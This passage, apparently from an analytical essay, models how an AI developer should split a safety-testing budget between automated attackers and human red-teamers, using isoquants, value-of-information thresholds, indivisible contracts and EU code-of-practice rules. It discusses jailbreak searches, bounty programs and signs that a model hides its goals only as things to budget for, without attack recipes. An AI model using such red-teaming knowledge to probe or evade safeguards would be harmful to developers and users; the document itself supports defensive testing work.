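The $37,000 still buys more automated testing than before, as much as $183,000 would have bought at the old rates. That testing alone is enough to find 99.6% of familiar failures. Almost all the remaining failures are novel, and a dollar of red-teaming is still twice as productive at finding those as a dollar of automation.

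If the developer had a fixed coverage target instead of a fixed budget, spending on both inputs would fall. Reaching 0.937 would take $29,000 of automation and $92,000 of red-teaming, or $121,000 in total. With a fixed budget, the developer spends the savings on raising coverage further, and most of that money goes to red-teamers because they are better suited to finding the remaining failures.

At ten times its original productivity, automation should get the whole $200,000. Its rate on novel failures rises to 0.02, equal to the human rate, and its rate on familiar failures rises to 0.3, compared with 0.005 for red-teamers. A dollar of red-teaming therefore no longer has an advantage in either class.

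| Automated productivity | Automated spending | Human spending | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $77,000 | $123,000 | 0.937 |
| 2 times | $60,000 | $140,000 | 0.969 |
| 5 times | $37,000 | $163,000 | 0.986 |
| 9 times | $30,000 | $170,000 | 0.990 |
| 9.9 times | $35,000 | $165,000 | 0.991 |
| 10 times | $200,000 | $0 | 0.991 |

The change is abrupt because, once the software has found nearly all the familiar failures, almost all those left to find are novel. People and software are perfect substitutes within a class of failures, so the isoquant in that region is almost straight. Just below ten times, red-teaming is slightly better value for finding novel failures and gets most of the money, but at ten times it loses that advantage.

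Coverage hardly changes at the switch. At 9.9 times, moving the whole budget to automation would lower coverage by only 0.03 percentage points, so a developer who isn't sure which side of the threshold it is on would lose little coverage by guessing wrong. The example also assumes that software can find every class of failure if it runs for long enough. If there were a third class that software could never find, a large enough budget would always include some red-teaming, however cheap automation became.

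Cheaper computing alone would not produce a fivefold gain. If the price of AI fell 13-fold, the earlier $200 batch would be only about 1.5 times as productive per dollar, because most of its cost is people's time.

The best split depends on the kind of improvement as well as its size. If only the rate on familiar failures rose fivefold, automated spending would fall to $31,000. If only the rate on novel failures rose fivefold, automated spending would rise to $112,000. The budget should therefore fund more human testers when automation gets faster at replaying old attacks, and fewer when an AI attacker gets better at inventing new ones.

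### Cobb-Douglas and CES forms

Economists usually start from more general production functions. The best known is Cobb-Douglas:

F = A^α × H^β.

The marginal products of the Cobb-Douglas function are α × F / A and β × F / H. Setting them equal gives A / H = α / β, so each input always gets a fixed share of the budget. If automation becomes k times as productive, F is multiplied by k^α at every split, so the best split does not change. Cobb-Douglas also implies that testing with no human spending provides no assurance, whereas the all-automated plan in the running example has a coverage of 0.664.

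The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form is more flexible:

F = (δ × A^ρ + (1 − δ) × H^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here δ reflects the relative importance of automation, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). When automation becomes k times as productive, the best ratio of automated to human spending is multiplied by k^(σ−1), so automation's share rises only if σ is above one. In the Cobb-Douglas case, σ equals one and the split stays the same.

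The forms can be compared by setting each one's constants to give the original split of $77,000 and $123,000. The CES form with σ = 0.36 also matches the coverage model's answer after the fivefold improvement.

| Automated productivity | Coverage model | Cobb-Douglas | CES, σ = 0.36 | CES, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $77,000 | $77,000 | $77,000 | $77,000 |
| 5 times | $37,000 | $77,000 | $37,000 | $152,000 |
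| 10 times | $200,000 | $77,000 | $25,000 | $173,000 |

In the coverage model, automated spending at ten times is $200,000. A CES curve fitted to the first two rows would give a fall to $25,000. The CES form cannot reproduce this reversal because its elasticity is constant. In the coverage model, the elasticity is about 0.64 at the original split and becomes extremely large once the familiar failures run out.

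The CES form does need fewer numbers than a model with many failure classes, and it may be adequate for small changes in price. But there is no good estimate of σ to borrow. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) uses a CES form to study how cheaper AI affects demand for workers in developing economies. It treats the elasticity between AI and labor as the key parameter, but notes that the published estimates it draws on concern traditional capital.

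### Data that would distinguish the models

The best evidence would come from testing the same model with several amounts of each input, including none. Like the railway experimenters, developers would need to know which failures were present, perhaps by training known weaknesses into a test copy of the model. They would also need to record the class of each failure they found and what it cost to find.

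Three runs would be enough for a first check. In the running example, the coverage model predicts these results:

| Spending | Familiar failures missed | Novel failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 automated | 5.0% | 81.9% |
| $100,000 human | 60.7% | 13.5% |
| Both | 3.0% | 11.1% |

The first two runs would supply all four rates, and the third would test the model, because each miss rate in the last row should be the product of the two above it. If the combined run missed clearly more than that, the two methods would tend to miss the same flaws within a class. If either input provided some assurance by itself, that would rule out Cobb-Douglas and any CES form with σ below one. To distinguish the coverage model from a CES form with a higher σ, developers would have to repeat the test at very different levels of spending and see whether the elasticity changed.

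The experiment would need many planted failures. With 100 in the novel class, chance alone could easily move the 11.1% figure by three percentage points in either direction.

Published comparisons provide far too little data to draw an isoquant. The test of ARTEMIS by Lin and colleagues provides roughly one point on each axis. The professionals agreed to work at least ten hours each, and ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, though the team counted only the first ten. Nobody tested a planned combination of the two on a shared budget. The participants found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, most of them found by only one or two people. That suggests many more remained, but nobody knows the full list, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from the results.

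Even the prices in that study are open to interpretation. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, a ratio of about 3.3. But they paid each participant a flat $2,000, or $200 an hour for ten hours of work, which raises the ratio to about 11.

Combining several studies would not easily fill the gaps, because each measures a different outcome. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* points out that red-teaming has no standard definition of success. Results from a study that counts solved challenges cannot go on the same isoquant as results from one that counts severe jailbreaks.

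Economists often estimate elasticities from what firms buy. If firms minimize costs, σ can be inferred from how strongly their mix of inputs responds to relative prices. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried this for computing power and researchers at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. With 27 annual observations, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured computing power directly. When they measured it by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data made the two inputs look like close substitutes or strict complements, depending on how computing power was measured.

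Safety testing would have the same problem. Automated tests would look much cheaper every year if counted by runs, but might look more expensive if counted by full evaluations of the newest model.

Past spending can also mislead when both inputs grow together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises this objection to estimates of how much software improvements contribute to AI progress, since computing power grew rapidly over the same years. A developer who increased both testing budgets with each release could not tell from its records which increase had led to the extra failures being found. It would have to vary the two budgets separately, for instance by running some tests with extra red-teamers and others with extra computing.

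*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* gives some idea of how well testers can forecast yields when choosing between a cheap and an expensive automated attacker. The researchers sampled 100 to 1,000 prompts from each attacker and extrapolated to budgets equivalent to 10,000 to 90,000 of the cheaper prompts. Their forecasts picked the better attacker in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100. Forecasts were therefore most reliable when the choice mattered most, but close cases were hard to predict even with known relative costs and hundreds of samples.

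Rates measured on one model may not hold for the next. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studied how to divide a limited number of attempts among a fixed library of automated attacks. Past success rates gave a strong starting order, but the scheduler needed feedback from new attempts to correct it when the target or its defenses changed. A developer could update a_i in the same way within a few hundred runs. Updating h_i would take much longer, because each observation takes part of a red-teamer's day.

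## Checking whether the isoquants are convex

The solution to the running example relied on isoquants that bow toward the origin. If they bow the other way, the same calculation gives the worst split on the budget line. Suppose assurance is A² + H² and the budget line is A + H = 10. The marginal products, 2A and 2H, are equal at A = H = 5, where assurance is 50, but spending the whole budget on either input gives 100.

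The isoquants in this example are quarter circles around the origin. Starting from (5, 5), moving one unit of spending from red-teaming to automation raises assurance from 50 to 52. It also raises the marginal product of automation to 12 and lowers that of red-teaming to 8, so moving the next unit gains even more. Assurance keeps rising until the whole budget goes to automation. The tangency condition still holds at (5, 5) because it depends only on the marginal products at that point, not on how they change nearby.

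### A practical test

The simplest check is to calculate assurance at the tangency point, at both corners and at several points in between. In the running example, coverage is 0.937 at the tangency point, 0.925 with $50,000 of automation, 0.859 with $150,000, and lower still at the corners, so the tangency point passes the check. The intermediate points matter because an isoquant can bend both ways and touch budget lines of the same slope in several places.

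A developer with a formula for assurance can also check how the marginal products change. Let F_AA be the change in MP_A when the developer spends a little more on automation, and F_HH the change in MP_H when it spends a little more on red-teaming. F_AH is the change in either marginal product when spending on the other input rises. With both inputs measured in dollars, the tangency point is the best split nearby if

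F_AA + F_HH − 2 × F_AH < 0.

For A² + H², the left side is 2 + 2 − 0 = 4, so the tangency point is a minimum. In the coverage model, the left side is minus the sum of w_i × m_i × (a_i − h_i)² over the failure classes, so it is never positive.

The inequality shows that overlap between the two methods does not by itself rule out a mix. In the coverage model, red-teaming makes later automation less productive because people have already found some of the failures. But adding more automation usually reduces automation's yield by more than red-teaming does. A mix is ruled out only if the methods reduce each other's yields more than their own.

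A developer without a formula for the isoquants could use the planted-failure experiment described earlier to compare three plans of equal cost: all automated, all human, and an even split of the budget. The trial budget should be close to the real one, because isoquants can bow away from the origin at low spending and toward it at higher spending.

### Thresholds in the release decision

In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. Whitmeyer (2024) explains the intuition in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When someone chooses from a short list of actions, each action is best over a range of beliefs. Information that moves beliefs only slightly within that range doesn't change which action is best. If a larger amount is useful, the value of information must rise at an increasing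 rate somewhere, which is the same pattern that caused the problem with A² + H².

Suppose a developer puts the chance that a new model is unsafe at 10% and will withhold it if the chance rises above 30%. A test gives a false alarm on 20% of safe models and a correct alarm on a share h of unsafe ones, its hit rate. After an alarm, the chance that the model is unsafe is

0.1 × h / (0.1 × h + 0.9 × 0.2),

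which exceeds 30% only if h is above about 77%. With a hit rate of 70%, an alarm raises the chance to 28%, and the developer releases the model anyway.

A 30% threshold fits a developer that gains 3 by releasing a safe model and loses 7 by releasing an unsafe one. The test is then worth 0.7h − 0.54 if its hit rate, h, is above 77%, and zero otherwise. Raising the hit rate from zero to 70% therefore adds nothing, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.07.

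The threshold can make a mix a bad idea, depending on how the developer combines the results. Suppose either method has a hit rate of 90% if the developer spends $100,000 on it and 70% if the developer spends $50,000, and the false-alarm rate is always 20%. Spending everything on one method is worth 0.09. If the developer splits the money evenly and considers each report separately, neither report can change the decision, so the $100,000 is wasted.

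If the developer considers the reports together and their errors are independent, two alarms raise the chance that the model is unsafe to 58%. Withholding the model after two alarms is worth 0.235, more than twice as much as the single stronger test. If the two methods always make the same mistakes, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 28%. With thresholds, it is therefore better to concentrate the budget on one method when separate committees read the automated results and the red-team findings, or when both methods are wrong about the same models.

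*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) examines when Radner and Stiglitz's result holds. The result requires that a very small amount of information change beliefs and the best action only very slightly. In one counterexample, someone is exactly undecided, so even a slight hint is useful. In another, a little more information slightly raises the chance of learning the truth for certain, and it has value from the start.

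Much of red-teaming resembles the last case. A working jailbreak is conclusive by itself, so even the first hour of searching is worth something if it might find one. This is why the value of evidence in the earlier release example was 5C, with no flat stretch at the beginning. Thresholds are a bigger problem for noisy evidence, such as benchmark scores, unchecked flags from an automated grader, or ambiguous signs that a model is hiding its goals.

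Chade and Schlee also prove that changing the units of information cannot remove the problem once the cost of information is taken into account. Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move beliefs, and finds that its value never shows increasing returns if the decision-maker gets the most useful information of each amount. A small budget can then buy a small chance of decisive evidence instead of a weak hint. When Whitmeyer instead assumes the least useful information of each amount, the first small amount is almost always worthless. A tester with little money should therefore choose tests that could settle the question, even if they probably won't.

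### Learning

Isoquants can also bow outward because testers improve with practice. A red-teamer may find little in the first few days with an unfamiliar system, and engineers may need several attempts before an AI attacker works well against it. If a small budget is split, it has to cover both learning periods, which leaves little money for testing once either method works well.

Suppose that in the running example each method's yield starts at zero and climbs toward the rates used earlier, reaching 63% of them after $30,000 of spending on that method. Spending x thousand dollars then does as much work as

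x − 30 × (1 − e^(−x/30))

thousand dollars did before. The coverage of three plans is as follows.

| Total budget | All automated | Half of each | All human |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.294 | 0.204 | 0.261 |
| $100,000 | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.529 |
| $200,000 | 0.641 | 0.854 | 0.770 |

With $50,000, the even split is the worst of the three plans. Each method gets $25,000, which buys only $8,000 worth of testing, while $50,000 spent on one method buys about $26,000 worth. With $200,000, the developer can afford to learn both methods, and the even split is clearly best. A $50,000 trial would have favored all-automated testing, which is the worst of the three at $200,000.

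There is little direct evidence on how quickly AI red-teamers learn, because published comparisons mostly report totals and first successes. A long wait for the first success does not prove learning. The experts who needed more than 27 hours to extract a model's hidden reasoning may have been learning, or they may have had a low but constant chance of success throughout. If red-teamers are learning, the gaps between later finds of similar difficulty should get shorter.

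Research on ordinary software suggests that studying one target for a long time is not always worthwhile. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2020) describes an assembly-line process for teams of human bug hunters and reports evidence that teams were more effective with a breadth-first approach, surveying many targets before studying any in depth. An AI developer could similarly have testers try several parts of a system briefly before paying anyone to master one.

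Learning matters less if it carries over from one model to the next. A team that tested the previous model already knows much of the system, so a budget too small for two new teams might still pay for a mix of experienced people and established tools. This is a reason to keep the same testers between releases, although major changes to a model's safeguards would make some of their knowledge obsolete.

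### How the two methods affect each other

People can make software more productive by supplying ideas for it to use, as OpenAI's testers did with DALL-E 3. Suppose that in the original running example, every $1,000 of red-teaming raises the software's rate on novel failures by 0.0001. The best amount to spend on automation, out of $200,000, then rises from $77,000 to about $100,000, and coverage rises from 0.937 to 0.965.

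The developer should move money from people to software, even though people supply the ideas that the software builds on. With $100,000 of human work to build on, the software finds novel failures six times as fast as it did alone. Without human work, it would be as weak as before, so the advantage of a mix over all-automated testing grows. The calculation assumes that people finish before the software starts. If both work at the same time, many of the ideas arrive too late for the software to use.

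Software can also help human testers. FAR.AI's random attacks mostly succeeded in the same places as its red-teamer, so a cheap automated search could have shown the red-teamer where defenses were weakest. A tester who wants many working attacks should send people to those places. If the goal is coverage, it may be better to send them where the software found nothing, because a human find would add most there.

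Sharing ideas can also weaken the case for a mix. If software learns to find everything people find, the two methods no longer have different strengths and the isoquants become straighter. The developer may then need only enough human work to keep the software supplied with new ideas. Likewise, people who see the software's results first may try variations of them instead of something else.

Economists call two sources of information complements if having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, require the relationship to hold in every decision problem. A developer making one release decision needs it to hold only for that decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove that one source can reduce the value of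 another only if some result from the first would change the decision by itself.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with two sources and three possible actions. At one starting belief, the first source can never change the decision on its own, yet consulting it makes the second 25% more valuable because it rules out a possibility that the second handles poorly. At another, both sources can change the decision, but they bear on different choices, and consulting the first more than doubles the value of the second. At a third starting belief, both bear on the same choice, and consulting the first cuts the value of the second from 2.5 to about 0.09.

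For a release decision, the interaction between the two methods favors using both when neither is enough alone or when they answer different questions. For example, automated tests might show whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, while red-teamers find out whether its safeguards would stop a user who asked for one. If only one question is open and either method could answer it, the interaction favors concentrating the budget on one method. Once an automated search has found a jailbreak serious enough to stop the release, paying people to find another adds almost nothing to that decision, although it could still help with fixing the model.

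### The spacing of isoquants

Testing can become much more expensive without any change in the shape of the isoquants. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs. They ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and found that a linear increase in newly found vulnerabilities requires exponentially more machines, but finding the same vulnerabilities twice as fast requires only twice as many.

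In tests on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight-line fit of vulnerabilities found against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by speeding up the clock on real runs. They assumed that machines share discoveries instantly, so real costs would probably rise even faster. AI attackers may follow a different curve, since they can reason about why an attack failed.

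If automated and human testers were interchangeable and together found log₂(1 + A + H) failures, finding five would take 31 units of spending, six would take 63, and seven would take 127. Each isoquant would be about twice as far from the origin as the one before, but all of them would be straight lines, as they are with a single failure class.

If the two methods instead found entirely different failures, the total would be log₂(1 + A) + log₂(1 + H). An even split of 31 units would find about eight failures, compared with five for either method alone. If the total were log₂(1 + A² + H²), the isoquants would be the same quarter circles as in the opening example. All three formulas have the same steeply rising cost once spending is large, so a developer can't tell from that cost alone how to divide its budget.

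### Large samples of noisy evidence

The flat stretch at low levels of information does not last. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, consider someone who buys many independent observations before making a decision. A few observations may be worthless, but the value of one more eventually falls exponentially. With n observations, the expected loss from not knowing the truth is roughly proportional to

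ρ^n / √n,

where ρ is a number between zero and one that is lower for more informative observations.

In large samples, n_1 observations from one test are about as good as n_2 from another when n_1 × ln ρ_1 = n_2 × ln ρ_2. A test with a 70% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate has a ρ of 0.864. Raising the hit rate alone to 90% lowers ρ to 0.707. One observation from the better test is then worth about 2.4 from the weaker one, regardless of the developer's prior beliefs or the stakes.

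Moscarini and Smith compare sources one at a time. Baker (2022), in *Consumer Theory for Cheap Information*, extends their method to dividing a budget among several sources. If only two states of the world are possible, such as "safe" and "unsafe", the approximate isoquants bow away from the origin, and in large samples the best plan spends nearly all the money on one source.

The penalty for mixing tests can be small. For example, one test might catch half of unsafe models and falsely flag 1% of safe ones, while another catches 99% and falsely flags 50%. The two are equally good in large samples, and by Baker's formula, an even mix needs only about 7% more tests than either alone. Baker also assumes that every observation is independent once the true state is fixed. Repeated automated tests rarely meet that condition because they tend to miss the same failures each time.

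The result changes when a model can be unsafe in several ways. A large sample's accuracy then depends mainly on the pair of states that is hardest to tell apart. If automated evaluations have trouble telling a safe model from one with novel failures, and human red-teamers have trouble telling a safe model from one with familiar failures, Baker's isoquants have inward kinks, and a mix of the two methods can be better than either alone.

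Baker's proofs assume that no single result is conclusive, so they do not strictly cover a search for jailbreaks. But the same worst-case reasoning works well in the running example. Making the two miss probabilities equal allocates about $70,000 to automation and $130,000 to red-teaming. The resulting coverage is 0.936, almost the same as at the exact solution.

Baker finds that isoquants are smooth and usually convex when the aim is to estimate a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a failure rate. They resemble those in the earlier example of combining human labels with automated judges. Some price ratios still lead to a corner solution, but where the isoquant is convex, a tangency point gives the lowest-cost mix.

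### Where convexity is likely to hold

The case for convex isoquants is strongest when a developer with a large budget is searching for several kinds of failure and someone confirms each find. The two methods have different strengths, confirmed finds are useful even at low spending, and the budget is large enough to cover the testers' learning period. A major developer's main search before a release probably meets these conditions, especially if its testers worked on the previous model. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody has measured these isoquants for AI testing.

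The isoquants also seem likely to be convex when an evaluator combines human and automated grades to estimate how often a model fails. The evaluator must still correct for bias in the automated grades, because buying more of them does not remove it.

The isoquants are least likely to be convex when a small evaluator tests an unfamiliar system for the first time. The evaluator may do better to choose one method and learn to use it well, even if the solution to an equation is an even split. The same applies when managers judge noisy reports separately, but there it may be cheaper to change how they read the reports than to give up one method.

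When testers have less time with a model, learning how it works takes up a larger share of that time. A team that needs three days to understand a system spends a seventh of a three-week engagement on learning, but more than half of a five-day one. If outside testers now get days instead of weeks, as Axios reported, some who used to benefit from mixing automated evaluations and human red-teaming may have to specialize in one, unless developers let them learn the system before the testing period begins.

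## Choosing among indivisible testing packages

Even with convex isoquants, a developer may be unable to buy the best mix, because suppliers often sell testing in indivisible packages, such as a two-week contract with a specialist firm or a license for a software company's complete test suite. Bounty programs also come as a unit. Anthropic (2025) announced an invitation-only program to test unreleased safeguards, which offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks and ended on May 18. Anthropic could choose whether to run the program, but a single day of it would have been worth little, since entrants needed time to get access and learn the system.

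When every package is indivisible, the isoquant is a set of separate points instead of a curve. It has no slope to set equal to the price ratio, so the developer has to compare the combinations it can afford.

### Human testing in blocks

In the running example, the best split of $200,000 was $77,000 for automated testing and $123,000 for red-teaming. Suppose a firm sells red-teaming only in blocks of $90,000, while the developer can still buy any amount of automation. The developer can then afford zero, one or two blocks of red-teaming and can spend the rest on automation.

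| Blocks | Human | Automated | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $200,000 | 0.664 |
| 1 | $90,000 | $110,000 | 0.922 |
| 2 | $180,000 | $20,000 | 0.875 |

One block is best. The developer loses 1.5 percentage points of coverage compared with the 0.937 at the point of tangency.

Rounding the tangency solution to the nearest block gives the right answer here, but not always. If blocks cost $81,000, two would come closer to $123,000 than one, yet one would give slightly more coverage (0.913 against 0.911). Calculating coverage for the options on both sides of the tangency solution is safer.

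Blocks also make the best plan change abruptly as the budget grows. With $222,000, the developer should buy one block and spend $132,000 on automation. With $223,000, it should buy two blocks and spend $43,000 on automation. The extra $1,000 cuts automated spending by two-thirds, whereas in the continuous case about 35 cents of each extra dollar went to automation. The two plans give nearly the same coverage around this budget, so the developer can choose either.

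### Set-up costs

Some testing becomes divisible only after a large upfront payment. Engineers may have to build an AI attacker, connect it to the model and check its grader before it makes its first useful attempt. OpenAI's training of GPT-Red is an expensive example.

Red-teaming has set-up costs too. Ahmad and colleagues describe a campaign in which the company first chooses the testers and the model versions they will see, then prepares interfaces and instructions. A version without safeguards may need separate technical work, because the company does not always have one ready.

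Suppose the developer can again buy red-teaming in any amount, but must pay $50,000 before running any automated tests. If it pays, it has $150,000 left to divide. The same steps as before give

2.25 − 0.043A = ln 0.72, so A ≈ 60 and H ≈ 90.

Coverage is 0.874, compared with 0.807 if the developer spends the whole $200,000 on red-teamers, so automation is still worth its set-up cost.

The cheapest mix with a coverage of 0.807 costs $119,000, so the developer can pay up to $200,000 − $119,000 = $81,000 for set-up before the all-human plan becomes better. If set-up costs slightly less than $81,000, the developer should spend about $130,000 on automation, including set-up, but if it costs slightly more, the developer should spend nothing on automation.

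The tangency condition correctly divides the money left after set-up, but it doesn't show whether to pay for set-up at all. Finding this switch therefore requires a separate comparison with the all-human plan.

The break-even figure also rises with the budget. With $400,000, the all-human plan achieves coverage of 0.932. A mix could match that for $195,000, so the developer could spend up to $205,000 on set-up, more than half its budget. Under an all-human plan of that size, most of the money goes to red-teamers searching slowly for familiar failures, so the developer gains more from software that finds them quickly.

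### Buying by gain per dollar

Buying packages in order of coverage per dollar until the money runs out can miss the combination with the most coverage. This example uses a $200,000 budget and three packages with invented numbers, and assumes for now that their coverage gains can be added together.

| Package | Price | Coverage added | Percentage points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert contract | $110,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
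| Bounty program | $100,000 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Test suite | $100,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under the rule, the developer buys the expert contract first. That leaves $90,000, which is too little for either of the other packages, so the developer ends up with 0.40. The bounty program and the test suite together cost exactly $200,000 and add 0.67.

According to Scarf (1994), in *The Allocation of Resources in the Presence of Indivisibilities*, the standard argument that prices lead a firm to its best plan requires a convex set of production possibilities and fails when economies of scale come from large indivisible units. Scarf instead offers a test based on quantities, which in the example means checking whether the developer could do better with a different set of packages. Swapping the expert contract for either the bounty program or the test suite alone would lower coverage, but swapping it for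 both gives the better plan. A developer who tries only one-for-one exchanges will therefore wrongly conclude that it has found the best plan.

The rule can do much worse than this. If a $1,000 package adds 0.01 and a $200,000 package adds 0.80, the rule selects the small one first because it adds more per dollar, leaving too little money for the large one. A simple fix is to compare the rule's choice with the best single package that fits the budget and take the better of the two. If the packages' gains simply add together, this gives a useful but weak guarantee of at least half the best possible total.

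Gain per dollar still gives an upper limit on the total gain. If the developer could buy fractions of packages, it would take the whole expert contract and nine-tenths of the bounty program, for a gain of 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.706. No combination of whole packages can exceed this, so a developer who has found the combination worth 0.67 can gain at most another 0.036 by searching further.

### Listing the combinations

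Choosing whole items to get the most value within a fixed budget is called the knapsack problem, after a hiker deciding what to pack under a weight limit. It can require specialized algorithms when there are many items, but a developer with a dozen testing packages can list every combination. Each package is either in or out, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 combinations, and a short program can drop those that exceed the budget and sort the rest by coverage.

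A full list also handles something that the standard knapsack problem leaves out. Its item values add up, but testing packages often find the same failures. Suppose the developer can afford any two of these three packages:

| Package | Familiar failures found | Novel failures found | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI attacker | 95% | 20% | 0.575 |
| Test suite | 90% | 15% | 0.525 |
| Expert contract | 20% | 80% | 0.500 |

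Multiplying miss rates within each class, as before, shows that the AI attacker and the expert contract together miss 4% of familiar failures and 16% of novel ones, for a coverage of 0.90. The AI attacker and the test suite miss 0.5% and 68%, for a coverage of only 0.658. Adding the figures in the last column would wrongly favor the second pair, whose total of 1.10 exceeds the maximum possible coverage of 1.

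Recalculating gains after each purchase would solve this problem, because the test suite adds only about 0.08 once the developer has the AI attacker. But it would not prevent the earlier mistake of buying something that leaves an amount of money the developer can't spend well.

The list can also include discounts, such as a lower price for two contracts with the same firm, and set-up costs that several packages share. Different sizes of the same package can be separate options. If the developer can also buy small amounts of ordinary automated testing, it should add the best use of each combination's leftover money before comparing the combinations.

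The method becomes impractical as the list grows, since 30 packages have more than a billion combinations. Few developers are likely to have 30 serious offers for one release, though, and estimating what each package would find is harder than comparing the combinations. Discarding a package just because another costs no more and finds more can rule out the best plan, which may include both. In the earlier example, the test suite costs as much as the bounty program and adds less, but the best plan is to buy both.

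### Making the choice smoother

The most direct remedy is to buy smaller units. If the red-teaming firm sold blocks of $30,000 instead of $90,000, the developer could buy four and spend $80,000 on automation. Coverage would then be within about 0.01 percentage points of the best possible. OpenAI can call on outside experts as needed through its Red Teaming Network, rather than recruiting people for one-off engagements before each major release. Automated testing is often easier to divide, because a developer can buy a few more queries.

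Red-teamers hired for shorter periods still have to learn the system, so ten one-day contracts with ten different people may produce very little. A retainer works better because the same people can return for a few days at a time.

Developers can also spread set-up costs over several releases. An AI attacker that costs $150,000 to build is too expensive for a single release with a $200,000 testing budget, because the break-even set-up cost is $81,000. Over three releases, it costs $50,000 per release, and each release gets coverage of 0.874.

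That calculation assumes the developer can borrow from its later budgets. If the whole $150,000 must come from the first release's budget, only $50,000 is left to test that model, and coverage is 0.503. The next two releases reach 0.937, but the average over all three is 0.792, slightly below the 0.807 from using only red-teamers. With a fourth release, the average rises to 0.828, but it doesn't show that the first model is still released poorly tested.

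Tools also need repairs as models change. If keeping the AI attacker useful costs $50,000 per release, it takes five releases rather than two to beat the all-human plan, even with interest-free borrowing.

Human red-teaming work can also be reused for later releases. When its bounty program ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4, so it did not have to recruit everyone again. Developers can also reuse automated tests built from red-teamers' findings, like those for DALL-E 3. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from one version may no longer apply after an update, which would limit how many releases can share their cost.

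A third remedy is to pool budgets across many risk areas. Suppose a developer tests ten equally important areas, each with the failure rates of the running example, and has $2 million in total. If red-teamers can divide a $90,000 block among areas, the developer can buy 14 blocks and spread them evenly. Average coverage is then 0.936, almost as high as with fully divisible testing.

If each area needs its own specialists, pooling the budgets hardly helps. The best plan buys two blocks in three of the areas and one in each of the others, which raises average coverage from 0.922 with separate budgets to 0.925. Pooling would help much more if testers could move between areas, but a virologist cannot spend the second week of a contract looking for flaws in a model's cybersecurity safeguards.

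Pooling makes gain per dollar a safer rule when there are many small packages and their gains add up, as they roughly do across unrelated risks. Buying packages in order of gain per dollar then falls short of the best total gain by less than the gain from the first package that does not fit the remaining budget. If no package provides more than 2% of the best total, the loss is below 2%.

None of these remedies helps an evaluator that has a single contract to test one model for one risk and needs specialists whom only one firm can supply. It cannot buy a smaller block, share its set-up costs with later work, or use the specialists elsewhere. Nor do they help a developer releasing an unusual model whose testing tools will not work on its next model. Both can use the tangency solution at most to decide which packages to ask suppliers about.

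### Required testing

A law, a customer or a company's own policy may require a minimum amount of outside or human testing. The minimum affects the plan only if it exceeds what the developer would have bought anyway. In the continuous version of the running example, a requirement to spend at least $100,000 on red-teamers changes nothing, because the best plan already includes $123,000 for them. A minimum of $150,000 lowers coverage from 0.937 to 0.925.

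When red-teaming comes in indivisible blocks, even a mild spending requirement can noticeably reduce coverage. If each block costs $90,000, a minimum of $100,000 forces the developer to buy two, and coverage falls from 0.922 to 0.875.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most advanced models. It requires developers who sign it to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. Systemic risks are the EU's term for large-scale dangers from such models. The chapter names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

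Outside testing does not have to involve human red-teaming. The chapter lists red-teaming as one example of an evaluation method, alongside question sets, benchmarks and simulations. It does require open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. A fixed question set would probably not meet that requirement, but an AI attacker might. The rule therefore sets a minimum for outside evaluation, but not necessarily for H.

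The chapter also requires enough time, staff and computing. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, including time to design the tests and analyze the results. This isn't a strict minimum, but it makes a two-day exercise hard to defend. Outside evaluators are also entitled to adequate time and resources, so each outside evaluation is likely to be a fairly large package.

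There are two exceptions. First, a developer can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already met the chapter's conditions. Among other things, the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Most models that advance the state of the art would presumably fail this test. Second, a developer can go without an outside evaluator if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

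According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, while other companies have to show it by other means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risks.

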